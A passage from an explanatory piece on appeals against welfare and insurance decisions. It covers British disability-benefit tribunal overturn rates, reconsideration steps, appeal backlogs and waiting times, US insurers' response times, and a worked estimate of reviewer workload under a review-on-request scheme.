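The overturn rate for British benefit decisions depends heavily on whether it counts all decisions or only those that reach a hearing. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that tribunal hearings overturned 3% of initial decisions on this disability benefit from 2021 to 2025. *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* reports that claimants won 60% of hearings about social security and child support. Both figures can be right because most decisions never reach a hearing. Claimants must first ask the department to reconsider, which changes the award in 28% of cases. Of those who complete that step after an initial decision, 34% appeal, and the department concedes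 19% of those appeals before the hearing.

Officials make these decisions after an assessment by a health professional. People still need a good appeal even when a human makes the first decision.

### Waiting for the answer

The arithmetic above treats a correction next year as equal to one before the payment stops, but the difference can be enormous for the person waiting. In early 2026 a British benefit appeal took around eight months, and well over 100,000 cases were waiting, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*. The queue has since grown. In April to June, tribunals received 55% more of these appeals than a year earlier but closed 9% more, and the number of open cases rose 63%.

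American insurers are much faster. In 2025 they took a median of about a day to answer an ordinary request for treatment, although the law allowed two weeks, and KFF thinks automation is part of the reason. Some patients wait far longer, and a refusal adds to the wait. For care after a hospital stay, an initial refusal delayed treatment by five or six days on average, and many patients had to pay a daily charge for the hospital bed during that time.

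Review on request takes little staff time partly because few people use it. Suppose the agency in the example wrote clearer letters and let people object by phone, so that half of those with a wrong decision asked for a review, along with 5% of everyone else. Reviewers would then see 63,500 cases and make about 8,500 net corrections, slightly more than if they had read all million files. This would take them 10,583 hours instead of 166,667. But that is five times the work of the original scheme, and an agency that improved its letters without hiring more reviewers would end up with a queue like the tribunals'.
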